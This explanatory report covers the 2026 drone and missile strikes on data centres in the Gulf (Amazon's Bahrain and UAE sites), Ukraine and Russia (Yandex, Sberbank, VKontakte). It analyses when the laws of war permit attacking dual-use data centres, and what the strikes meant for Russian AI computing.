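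By the next day, a company's premises in Bahrain were on fire. The interior ministry attributed the fire to an Iranian attack but did not name the company. The Financial Times, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified it as Amazon, which did not respond to requests for comment, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (2026). Business Today's *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* (2026), also relying on the Financial Times, places the strike at the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's main telecommunications company, which hosts some of Amazon's equipment. The ministry said nothing about the extent of the damage or about casualties, according to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026).

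MEA Tech Watch described this as apparently the first confirmed strike under the new threat. At the time, "confirmed" was too strong, because the link to Amazon depended on one anonymous source. The evidence became much stronger in September, when Amazon dated the loss of the second Bahraini zone to April in a notice, though it did not say what happened there. If the Batelco strike caused the loss, it harmed customers more than the near miss in March, because it took away the zones they had fallen back on.

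AWS's Bahrain region may have been disrupted before that. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* reported a disruption later in March that AWS did not list as a new event. In an undated statement, Amazon said the conflict had disrupted the region and many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world. Amazon did not say whether there had been another strike or whether the damage from 2 March was still causing problems.

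The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it later collapsed. Iranian state media then claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*. State media said the strike was a response to alleged American strikes on a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, near the Iraqi border.

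Amazon's September notice attributes the loss of the region to the damage in March and April and mentions no later strike. This does not settle whether one happened, because a later strike would not have changed that explanation. The region had already been out of service for months by the summer, so a hit then would have given Amazon more to rebuild but made little difference to customers. For now, the destruction of the site remains an Iranian claim. Amazon has confirmed the two direct hits in the Emirates, the damage from a nearby strike in Bahrain and the loss of a second Bahraini zone in April.

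### The Gulf's AI plans

The Emirates had spent years persuading American officials to sell them the best AI chips, and the Trump administration eventually gave them the same access as European countries. In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, Emirati leaders unveiled plans for a complex of data centres that would need 5 gigawatts of power. At full power all year, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours, equal to 9 per cent of the International Energy Agency's estimate for all the world's data centres in 2025. Officials from both countries said that OpenAI would be the first tenant and planned eventually to take a fifth of the capacity.

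By September 2026 OpenAI still had not signed a lease, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The newspaper said the deal appeared to have stalled, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment. The war may have contributed to the delay, but disputes over price, chips or power supply can also hold up a project of this size.

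The attacks give investors a reason to hesitate that will outlast the repairs. Shires told Desmarais that companies plan data centres over very long periods, so an event like this raises the risk of the whole investment. As a hypothetical example, if an owner needs ten years to earn back the cost of a site and the chance of a crippling attack is 5 per cent in any year, the chance of at least one such attack in that time is about 40 per cent. A risk that seems tolerable for one year can therefore put off an investor who has to commit for ten. Before the war, the research firm Mordor Intelligence expected the Emirati data-centre market to grow from $3.29 billion in 2026 to $7.7 billion in 2031.

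Amazon says that it is replacing the damaged equipment in the Emirates and remains committed to its customers in both countries. It has not announced that it is leaving, but it has given no date for reopening either region, and it has many other places to build. The company plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, most of it on new infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A few weeks before it told customers in the Gulf that some of their data could not be recovered, it announced a $6 billion campus in Louisiana, its third in that state.

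Justin Copie, who runs Innovative Solutions, an Amazon business partner, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce AI computing capacity is. If he is right, the Gulf's main risk is that companies will build the same data centres elsewhere. But scarcity also helps the Gulf, because a company that cannot get enough power or land at home may accept some danger to get both. The Emirates are considering putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

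## When the laws of war allow an attack on a data centre

The laws of war allow an armed force to attack a data centre only if the site is a military objective. The force must also keep the expected harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain, and take care to reduce that harm. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck Amazon's buildings because these supported enemy forces. The law requires a reason of that kind, but Iran also needed good grounds for believing it before launching the drones.

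The laws of war apply once fighting has begun, and they bind the aggressor and the victim equally. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force in the first place. A state at peace that bombed a rival's AI project, as Hendrycks and his co-authors imagined, would have to justify the strike under both the Charter and the laws of war.

### Which states the treaty binds

States wrote most of these rules into *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Russia and Ukraine are parties. Iran, Israel and the United States are not, as Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt note in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The rules apply to those three through customary law, which binds every state because states generally follow it and accept it as law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions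 of 12 August 1949* lists the Emirates and Kuwait as parties, but their membership does not bind Iran.

Customary law has the same definition of a military objective as the Protocol and the same rules on proportionality and precautions, so for most purposes the difference between them is small. It matters more for reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law, because the Protocol forbids them against civilian objects. Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026) reports that President Zelensky said Ukraine was responding in kind to Russian strikes, including those on data centres. Retaliation alone cannot make a civilian data centre a lawful target, so Ukraine needs a military reason for each one it hits.

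The United States disputes that customary law forbids such reprisals. Even if they are allowed, a state would first have to demand an end to the enemy's violation, try other means and give a warning, according to Just Security's primer *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. It could then retaliate only against the state that broke the law, so Iran could not answer an American violation by destroying a civilian data centre in the Emirates.

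### What makes a data centre a military objective

Article 52(2) of the Protocol sets two conditions. The object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian, and no armed force may attack it. The same test applies to dual-use objects, because the law has no middle category for them.

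A data centre normally contributes to military action through its present use or its purpose, meaning the enemy's intended future use. Klonowska and Schmitt regard storing military intelligence, supporting the planning of operations and running military AI as clear cases. The Israeli military, for example, reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Storing staff records for civilian employees with no part in military work, such as park rangers, would not count. A company's contract with an army would not count either, because the data centre itself must contribute to military action. Tasnim's list of companies' facilities therefore does not show that any particular building meets this test.

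Lawyers differ on how closely a data centre's contribution must be linked to the fighting. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual accepts a contribution that is neither direct nor proximate, whereas a study group of the International Law Association requires a proximate link. Klonowska and Schmitt think the threshold is fairly low, and that the requirement that an attack offer a definite military advantage does more to limit attacks.

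The advantage must be concrete and military. Political, economic and psychological gains do not qualify, and neither does general pressure on the enemy to give up. Backups make this condition hard to apply to the cloud. UNIDIR argues that an attacker should assess the advantage without regard to backups. Klonowska and Schmitt likewise think destroying one of several copies of military data still offers a definite, though limited, advantage. This is hard to accept where the loss would have no noticeable effect on the army. Under the treaty, the attacker must judge the advantage by the circumstances at the time, which surely include a working copy in another city.

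### How much military use is enough

The law is clearest when only the military uses a data centre. Kalpouzos told The Intercept that a data centre used "solely or primarily for military applications is targetable", and he includes those that support the Pentagon's shared cloud contract. Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. One was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards, and it would also be targetable if they ran operations from it.

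Just Security's primer is clear that a smaller military share can be enough, and Kalpouzos did not rule this out. A power station that supplies a command post contributes to military action even if civilians use nearly all its electricity. On this reasoning, a few racks of military servers could turn a large commercial data centre into a military objective, if destroying it also offered a definite advantage. Buzatu (2026) also accepts in *Bombing Clouds* that commercial data centres may qualify in some circumstances.

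The digital rights organisation SMEX, by contrast, argues in *Dual-use and dual damage* (Kayyali, 2026) that data centres should not be lawful targets at all. But it also wants governments and companies to take precautions so that data centres "do not become lawful targets", so it accepts that they could. It judges that destroying a data centre now would probably harm civilians far more than it would help the attacker militarily. That is a good reason to keep armies out of data centres that civilians use, but it does not make data centres legally exempt from attack.

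Because a small share of military use may be enough to make an object a military objective, it matters where one object ends and the next begins. If an army uses one of several tanks in a fuel depot, only that tank can be a military objective. But if it stores goods in one corner of a warehouse, most lawyers treat the whole building as the objective. The primer takes the minority view that the rest of a building stays civilian if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. This view would seldom protect the rest of a data centre, because fire and the water used to fight it spread well beyond the point of impact, as they did in the Emirates.

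### Doubt and possible future use

An attacker will often be unsure what a data centre is doing. If there is doubt whether an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is contributing to military action, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is not. The Pentagon's manual contains a similar presumption, but neither document requires the attacker to be certain. Klonowska and Schmitt think that the evidence an attacker needs depends partly on the value of the target and on the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong.

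They insist that an attacker must establish what a building is for before striking it. If the Guards really struck Amazon's sites to "identify" their role, the purpose they announced was therefore unlawful. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports Iran's further, more specific claim that the American military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

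Moffet and Travers found no public information to support Iran's claims and conclude that the attacks were probably war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt are more cautious, saying that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that outsiders cannot make a final judgement without the facts. A lack of public evidence does not show that the buildings were purely civilian. But the presumption of civilian status meant that Iran needed evidence of its own, and RUSI judges that it probably had none, which greatly weakens Iran's case.

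Another dispute is over how likely the enemy's future use of a building must be before it can be attacked. The Pentagon's manual refers to "intended or possible use in the future", as Mark Lattimer of the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights points out in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026). Klonowska and Schmitt would require near certainty. Just Security's primer requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the building, and excludes worst-case assumptions.

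In *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Casey Biggerstaff, who teaches law at West Point, also relies on what a reasonable attacker would conclude. He cites the US Navy's example of a civilian airport, whose runways can become a military objective once the enemy's air bases are out of action. By analogy, if an army lost its own data centres and had a standing contract for commercial ones, an attacker might reasonably expect it to move its work to them. But providers can move work between data centres so easily that, if the mere possibility of military use were enough, an attacker could lawfully hit nearly any large one, and the presumption of civilian use would give little protection.

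### Economic value

The United States holds that an object can qualify as a military objective by contributing to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability". Oil for export is the usual example, because the revenue helps to pay for the war. Most states and commentators reject this reading. They object that nearly every productive business in a country at war helps to sustain the war, so few would remain protected from attack. The military gain is also uncertain, because lost revenue affects the fighting only indirectly, through markets, budgets and procurement.

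Biggerstaff describes the American position as narrower than its critics suppose. The United States judges each target on its facts and does not treat revenue alone as enough to justify an attack. A former Pentagon general counsel argued that each further link between an object and the fighting makes the military advantage less likely to be definite. Biggerstaff argues that an attacker can sometimes trace the money from a particular facility to military operations, most easily where the enemy depends on one source of income. He cites the head of Ukraine's security service, who attributes around 90 per cent of Russia's defence budget to oil extraction and refining.

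Even on Biggerstaff's argument, few commercial data centres would qualify. A site that handles card payments and web shops for thousands of businesses earns the state some tax, but nobody could trace that money to a particular military operation. A data centre that ran the sale of a state's oil would come closer to qualifying. The aim of disrupting the Gulf's economies would not justify Iran's strikes under either reading, so Iran's legal case depends entirely on its claim that the data centres were used for military purposes.

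An attacker with both military and economic motives may still be breaking the law. Lattimer notes that the International Criminal Court has held that an attack can be a crime against civilians even if it also targeted a legitimate military objective and harming civilians was not the main aim. Judges have also inferred from disproportionate attacks that civilians were the real target. A government that repeatedly blacked out banks and hospitals for a trivial military gain might therefore fail to convince a court that its attacks were lawful, even if it named a military user each time.

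### Which civilian harm counts

Even when a data centre qualifies as a military objective, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". There is no formula for the comparison. Backups matter here too, because they can reduce the military advantage of an attack, and a small advantage can justify only a little civilian harm.

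Australia and Belgium declared when they joined the Protocol that they would measure the advantage from an attack as a whole. Hitting one availability zone in a cloud region might gain almost nothing, because the army's work would continue in the others. Hitting every zone at once could stop that work, so the attacker could claim a much larger advantage. But civilians would also lose their backups, which would increase the harm to be weighed against that advantage.

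The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a military objective in its entirety, so damage to its civilian parts does not count as civilian harm. Israel applied this view to its 2021 strike on the Jalaa building in Gaza, which contained media offices. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disagrees and would count damage to the civilian parts, which in a shared data centre means any servers the attacker could identify as purely civilian. Both sides count harm to civilians in the building and to civilian property nearby.

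Data centre staff are normally civilians, who lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR asks whether working at a dual-use data centre could count as direct participation. The ICRC's test requires an act that is likely to cause military harm directly and has the specific purpose of helping one side against the other. Hickey and colleagues warn that an adversary might apply this test to an engineer who refines a model that picks out targets. An engineer who keeps the cooling running for every customer seems far from meeting it.

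Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". Some say an object must be physical, so the loss of a hospital's records does not count as damage, although any resulting injury to patients would. Others say this fails to protect what civilians most need from a data centre, because its owner can buy new servers but may be unable to recreate the records. On the second view, Amazon's loss of customer data in the Gulf would count as damage even if nobody was physically hurt. UNIDIR asks whether military data could itself be a military objective, which an attacker might destroy by bombing the building that holds it.

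Harm away from the site counts if the attacker could reasonably foresee it and it involves death, injury or physical damage. Klonowska and Schmitt give the loss of critical medical services as an example. Losing access to bank accounts, as people in Dubai did, does not count unless it led to physical harm such as severe hunger. It is unsettled whether the loss of a working system can count by itself.

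This line is difficult to draw in practice. Outages after Ukraine's strikes on the Russian company Yandex affected both digital wallets and glucose monitors, according to the Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026). Being unable to pay for a taxi is an inconvenience, but a diabetic without a reliable glucose reading could be in danger. Moffet and Travers point to software that runs water supplies and desalination plants. Disabling such software could threaten civilians' survival in Kuwait, which gets roughly 90 per cent of its drinking water from desalination. The Protocol gives water supplies special protection. But an attacker can weigh only the harm it can foresee, so providers' secrecy about their clients can lead it to underestimate the harm to civilians.

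Moffet and Travers conclude that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centres, and that even a data centre with real military use may be an unlawful target. They draw on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. It treats a cyberattack on a whole data centre as indiscriminate if the attacker could have used a more precise tool against the military servers. A missile cannot hit only those servers, so Moffet and Travers think it would probably be indiscriminate too. But the manual's reasoning depends on a more precise method being available. If hacking would not work, an attacker who accepts the American view would reply that the missile was aimed at a specific military objective, the building.

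### Precautions by the attacker and the defender

Whoever plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that reduce the harm to civilians. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that, at least on the ICRC's view, an attacker should cut off the military users by hacking if that would work. The Protocol also requires a warning when circumstances permit. A few days' notice would let a bank copy its data abroad, but the army could do the same, so an attacker might refuse to give notice.

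The defender has duties as well. Article 58 requires states, "to the maximum extent feasible", to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, and to avoid placing military objectives in densely populated areas. Moffet and Travers infer that states must physically separate the data centres their armies use from civilian ones, just as they must not put a munitions factory in a residential district. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty requires this separation.

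Klonowska and Schmitt describe three ways to comply. An army can stay out of civilian data centres, as South Korea's does by keeping defence documents in a central facility. When North Korea attacked that facility in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. An army that needs a commercial provider can use separate buildings or modules, such as the self-contained units that Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If it has to share a site with civilian users, it can at least avoid sites that support hospitals and banks.

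Governments have considerable room to interpret the word "feasible". Israel argues that large technology companies give it computing capabilities that state-owned data centres could not. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at a firm that advises technology companies, say that many providers cannot yet separate military work from civilian work, particularly when a government buys the same product as everyone else. Providers usually separate customers with access controls and other software, which protect secrets but do not protect the building from attack, and the customers' work still runs on shared machines. Even if a defender fails to separate military and civilian work, the attacker still has its own obligations to civilians.

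### A campus with one military hall

Suppose a campus has ten separate halls, each with 1,000 servers. An army rents 400 servers in one hall to run software that selects targets. Banks and a hospital group use most of the rest. The attacker has good evidence that the software runs somewhere on the campus, but does not know which hall it is in.

The army has only 4 per cent of the servers, but few of the lawyers would rule out an attack for that reason alone, because targeting software plainly contributes to military action. However, each hall is a separate object with only a one in ten chance of holding the software, so the attacker must presume that it is civilian. Bombing all ten would be certain to destroy the software, but would also mean deliberately destroying nine civilian buildings. The attack is therefore unlawful before anyone weighs the harm. If spies narrowed the choice to two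 halls, each would have an even chance of holding the software, and commanders might disagree about whether that was enough. The information could also be out of date within hours if the provider moved the software.

The attacker might instead aim at the substation that supplies the whole campus. By the same reasoning as for the power station and the command post, the substation contributes to military action, and the attacker does not need to know which hall runs the targeting software. If there were no backup generators, the strike would stop that software without damaging any servers, but it would also cut off the banks and the hospitals. The attacker would have to count any patients it could expect to die, but lawyers have not settled whether the lost services also count. If the army had a copy of its software elsewhere, the military gain would be small, and even a moderate risk to patients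 could make the attack unlawful.

If all 10,000 servers are in one very large building, the whole building becomes a military objective on the majority view, and the attacker no longer needs to know where the 400 military servers are. Lawyers disagree most sharply about this case. On the American and Israeli view, the loss of the other 9,600 servers does not count against the attack. On the ICRC's view, the attacker must count the loss of those it could identify as civilian. Moffet and Travers would probably call the strike indiscriminate. All sides would count the foreseeable deaths of patients.

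If the provider of the ten separate halls announced that the army's work was in hall seven, a lawful attack would become easier. The attacker could strike that hall, subject to proportionality, but could not justify hitting the other nine. The 600 civilian servers in hall seven would be at greater risk, and neither the army nor the provider would want to publicise a target. Hickey and colleagues recommend publicising the civilian uses instead. An attacker that knows a campus keeps hospitals running must take that into account, even if it does not know where the military servers are.

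Moving the 400 servers to a military base would do more, because nothing on the campus would then contribute to military action, and the disputes about shared buildings and civilian data would no longer arise there. Better access controls inside the same hall would not achieve this. The attacker would also have to know about the move and believe it was permanent, because a provider can usually move military work back into a hall.

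## Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centres from September 2026

In mid-September 2026 Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres and internet providers far more often. Ukraine responded in October with drone attacks on five large sites in Russia, including three that belonged to Yandex, a technology company whose services millions of Russians use every day. Russia said it was cutting off the Ukrainian army and Ukraine said it was retaliating, but most of the documented losses fell on civilians.

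### Kyiv from mid-September

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, dates the increase in Russian strikes to mid-September, according to NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). ISW thinks the Kremlin, after setbacks on the battlefield, was looking for "alternative defeat mechanisms", meaning other ways to defeat Ukraine, and hoped to weaken the Ukrainian economy.

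Attacks on 23 September interrupted the internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Ukraine's digital ministry (Nelon, 2026, *Russian Strikes Hit Ukrainian Data Centers, Disrupting Internet for About 100,000 Households*). Ukraine had moved much of the state's data to servers abroad in 2022, and *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that this limited the damage. Foreign servers can protect stored data, but they cannot replace the local equipment that connects households to the internet.

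On 25 September Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that houses a data centre of the telecommunications company Datagroup. The data centre was damaged, but the company said all its services kept running from backup sites. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that a strike the next day hit an office building with a data centre run by Cosmonova, that the data centre had to shut down, and that several television channels lost their broadcasts. Datagroup's backup sites probably explain much of the difference in disruption, though the damage may also have been worse at Cosmonova.

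These data centres shared buildings with ordinary offices in a large city, so attacks on them also endangered people who had nothing to do with computing. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) describes an attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district on 25 September that killed at least three people. The mayor, Vitali Klitschko, said it injured seven more, including a child.

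The Russian Defence Ministry announced on 27 September that its drones had struck data centres in Kyiv belonging to Omega Telecom and the mobile operator Kyivstar. It said the centres had supplied fast internet to the Ukrainian armed forces, whose soldiers were now on an involuntary "digital detox", according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Soldiers use the internet to fight, so this could be a valid military reason for the strikes. But a mobile operator also connects civilians, and the ministry's joke about a detox does not show how the strikes affected any military operation.

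Prime Minister Koretskyi said Russian attacks had damaged about ten data centres in Kyiv in September, according to Первак's report for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*. He said Russia was attacking digital infrastructure as systematically as it attacked the power grid. Sauer (2026) reports in *Russia strikes at heart of Ukraine’s digital economy* that, with winter approaching, officials feared for the networks that support banks, payments and public services.

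The Associated Press writes that the American war with Iran had drained stocks of Patriot interceptors, and that Russia took advantage of the shortage. This made Ukraine's infrastructure easier to hit, but it probably mattered more for power stations than for data centres. Ukraine keeps its scarce and expensive Patriots mainly for ballistic missiles, and the Russian ministry said it had used Geran attack drones against the data centres.

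### Russian claims in October

On 6 October the Russian ministry said its drones had hit four more data centres in large Ukrainian cities, including one belonging to the telecommunications company Ukrtelecom. It said they handled state and commercial data and that the army was among their users. Four days later it claimed strikes on a data centre belonging to the commercial bank UkrSibbank in Kyiv and one called Tenet in Odesa, and said the Ukrainian army used both to process and store intelligence. Sputnik's *俄军周内6次打击乌克兰数据中心* (2026), a Chinese-language report by Russian state media, counted these as six strikes in a week.

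At the end of the month, Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) reported five data centres hit in all of October, also based on the ministry's reports. That total cannot be right if Russia hit six in one week of October, unless it excludes some without explanation. The ministry's claims therefore cannot establish how many sites Russia hit without support from Ukrainian companies or officials.

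The claim about UkrSibbank matters most legally, because a bank's data centre is normally civilian. Sputnik repeats the ministry's claim that the centre was used for military purposes but offers no evidence.

### Three Yandex sites in four days

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, along with taxis, payments, maps, online shopping and a cloud service for other companies. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that these services were "concentrated in just a few data centers", which made them an excellent target. Ukraine attacked three of Yandex's six data centres between 8 and 11 October, then two sites serving other companies.

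| Date | Site | Owner or main user | Who confirmed the attack | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Yandex | Fire; all operations stopped |
| 9 October | Kaluga region | Yandex | Yandex | Several modules out of action |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Yandex | All operations stopped; dozens of cloud services disrupted |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Sberbank | Extent of damage unknown; the bank reported no disruption |
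| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte | Reported by the Associated Press | Extent of damage unknown |

The fire at Sasovo began overnight, and Yandex confirmed within hours that it had suspended work there, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026). The next site attacked, in the Kaluga region, had a design capacity of 63 megawatts. Yandex had called it its most powerful data centre in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026). The complex planned in Abu Dhabi, one of the newest AI projects, would need about 80 times as much power.

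The drones knocked out only part of the Kaluga site. Yandex said it was very difficult to estimate when the equipment would work again, and its shares fell by about 4 per cent, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). The Vladimir data centre went offline completely two days later. NV's *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (2026) describes failures in Yandex's cloud and consumer services.

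Like Amazon, Yandex had planned for one site to fail at a time, and it had run drills for an accident that disabled one of its data centres. If its six sites were the same size, the company would need 20 per cent more servers than its normal work requires to keep everything running after losing one. To withstand the loss of three, it would need twice as many as normal work requires. Preparing for an enemy that can choose to hit several sites is therefore much more expensive than preparing for an accident at one. With only the 20 per cent margin, losing three sites would leave enough servers for 60 per cent of the work. The actual loss was smaller because part of Kaluga survived.

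The outages spread well beyond Yandex's own apps. Payments and online orders failed, and people lost access to their personal data. A Moscow taxi driver told the Associated Press that he had to cancel rides because he couldn't reach his passengers, and another resident couldn't collect an order. The outages also disrupted some large companies and banks that rented computing from Yandex for a time. Arbitration courts, which hear business disputes in Russia, reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions. Many people in other former Soviet countries also use Yandex, so the failures probably reached them too.

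The same report describes the disruption to banking, taxis and chatbots as lasting, but also cites Yandex's statement that it restored most key cloud services within days. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that most services were working again by 11 November. For most users the harm lasted days or weeks, but the damaged buildings will take longer to repair. Experts consulted by the Russian business daily Kommersant expected replacing the equipment to take about six months.

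Yandex recovered by moving its main systems to reserve sites it had prepared. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said his ministry had helped the company find more space, according to *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site ServerNews. Yandex also made its cloud services free until the end of October, much as Amazon had suspended billing in the Gulf.

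### Data that Yandex could not restore

A month after the strikes, Yandex announced that it had restored access to 97.16 per cent of its cloud customers' data and that the remaining 2.84 per cent was permanently lost. It blamed "critical damage to equipment" and the lack of backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex also withdrew its forecast of annual revenue.

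Meduza estimates from Yandex's 2025 results that the loss could be about 100,000 terabytes and tens of millions of files. The estimate assumes that 2.84 per cent refers to everything in Yandex's cloud. The Moscow Times writes that it refers only to data affected by the strikes, in which case the loss would be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Yandex's statement supports Meduza's reading. But EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026) points out that the company did not explain how it had calculated the percentages, how much data they covered or how many customers had lost data. An average also does not show how unevenly the loss fell. A small firm that kept its only accounts on a burnt server may have lost everything.

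Yandex has since switched on backups by default for new virtual machines, the rented servers customers control by software. Such backups would have helped in October only if the copies were in a building the drones did not hit. The company has also opened new availability zones in undisclosed places, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

Russian policy made the losses worse, because the state requires companies to store data in Russia, within reach of Ukrainian drones. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes had "saved the Russian internet from isolation", because companies would now have to move their computing, most likely to Europe. His prediction depends on the Kremlin relaxing its rules and on European providers accepting Russian customers despite sanctions. Yandex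 first turned to other data centres in Russia.

### Balakovo and St Petersburg

On 14 October drones attacked a data centre at Balakovo, on the Volga. It belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and one of the country's two leading AI developers. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report, calls the site the biggest data centre in the country. Alexander Vedyakhin, the bank's first deputy chief executive, confirmed the attack and said all its systems were working normally.

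Some Russian commentators took this as proof that Sberbank had protected its buildings better than Yandex. That is possible, but the bank may also have had copies of its systems elsewhere, or the drones may have hit a part of the site that was not yet in use. In 2024 the state news agency RIA Novosti reported that Balakovo would host Russia's biggest supercomputer, which is not due to start work until 2027. Sberbank also had an interest in reassuring its depositors. The Associated Press lists banking among the services that failed in October, but those failures could have been at other banks that used Yandex's cloud.

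The Balakovo data centre gets its electricity from a nearby nuclear power plant. Neither the plant nor a nearby hydroelectric station reported any damage. But a drone that misses a data centre beside a reactor could do far more harm than the loss of the servers, and an attacker has to take that into account.

Four days later Ukraine struck a data centre in St Petersburg that serves VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. VKontakte disclosed little about the damage.

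### The count of 27

NBC News counted 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October 2026, the same number that CEOBS cites. A rough tally of individual reports comes to 26. Twenty are from the war between Russia and Ukraine: ten sites in Kyiv that the Ukrainian prime minister reported as damaged, six strikes that the Russian ministry claimed in early October and four Russian sites that Ukraine had hit by then. The war with Iran adds three Amazon sites in March, the second Bahraini zone in April and two data centres in Tehran.

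That is close to 27, but the match may be a coincidence. The Russian claims are unconfirmed, one of Amazon's sites was damaged only by a nearby strike, and a building that drones hit twice may appear once in one list and twice in another. The rough total also counts damaged buildings and separate attacks together. If all 27 attacks took place in Russia and Ukraine, at least seven are missing from this tally. That is quite possible, since the prime minister's figure covers only Kyiv in September. The count stops a day before the strike in St Petersburg.

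Most of the attacks happened within about a month. Even if the count covers both wars, roughly three quarters of the attacks were part of the war between Russia and Ukraine, and nearly all of those came after mid-September.

### Whether Ukraine was aiming at AI

Reuters wrote that the strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, and some evidence supports this. Sasovo and Vladimir held all three of Yandex's supercomputers, the large clusters of chips it uses to train its models, and Balakovo was to receive Sberbank's next one. President Putin has put AI at the centre of his economic plans, hoping it will make up for a labour shortage that the war has worsened.

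An attacker that only wanted to disrupt the economy could well have chosen the same buildings because they were among the largest in Russia and belonged to the companies people depended on most. Kaluga was not known to hold a supercomputer, and the site in St Petersburg served a social network. Ukraine had also been bombing refineries and the warehouses of Russia's biggest online shops, Wildberries and Ozon. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) presents the data centres as a new part of this campaign against large businesses, and reports that Kyiv describes the attacks as retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets. The evidence fits an economic campaign somewhat better, with damage to Russian AI as a welcome extra.

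### How far the strikes set back Russian AI

Klimarev told the Associated Press that the attacks "effectively" set Russia "far behind in the AI race". He reasoned that such fragile and expensive equipment could hardly have survived, and that soot from a fire harms electronics even where no drone has hit. Satellite images showed serious damage to Yandex's data centres, and other observers also thought the fires had probably ruined many of the best chips. But when the article came out on 22 October, Yandex had not yet disclosed what had happened to its supercomputers.

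Four days later Yandex announced that all three of its supercomputers had survived undamaged. It had removed them from their old buildings and was installing them at new sites, where they would keep running its services and training its language models, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). If this is true, Klimarev's main reason for thinking that Russia had fallen far behind was wrong.

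Yandex had good reasons to play down the damage, and it did not speak about the machines until 18 days after the first strike. Soot can also cause faults that engineers find only after they switch the equipment back on. But the company has admitted other serious losses, including customer data it could not restore. Its statement is also consistent with the satellite images, because a fire can destroy one hall of a data centre and leave the machines in the next one intact but without power. A successful restart would be the best evidence that Yandex was right, but the company has not given a date for one.

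#### How much computing was hit

According to Reuters, Yandex has three working supercomputers and Sberbank has two. At least three of the five were therefore in buildings that drones attacked. Sberbank's more powerful one, Christofari Neo, is in Moscow and was not at any of the five sites. Three out of five is a poor measure of Russia's AI computing as a whole, because the machines differ in size and both companies may also have AI chips in ordinary servers.

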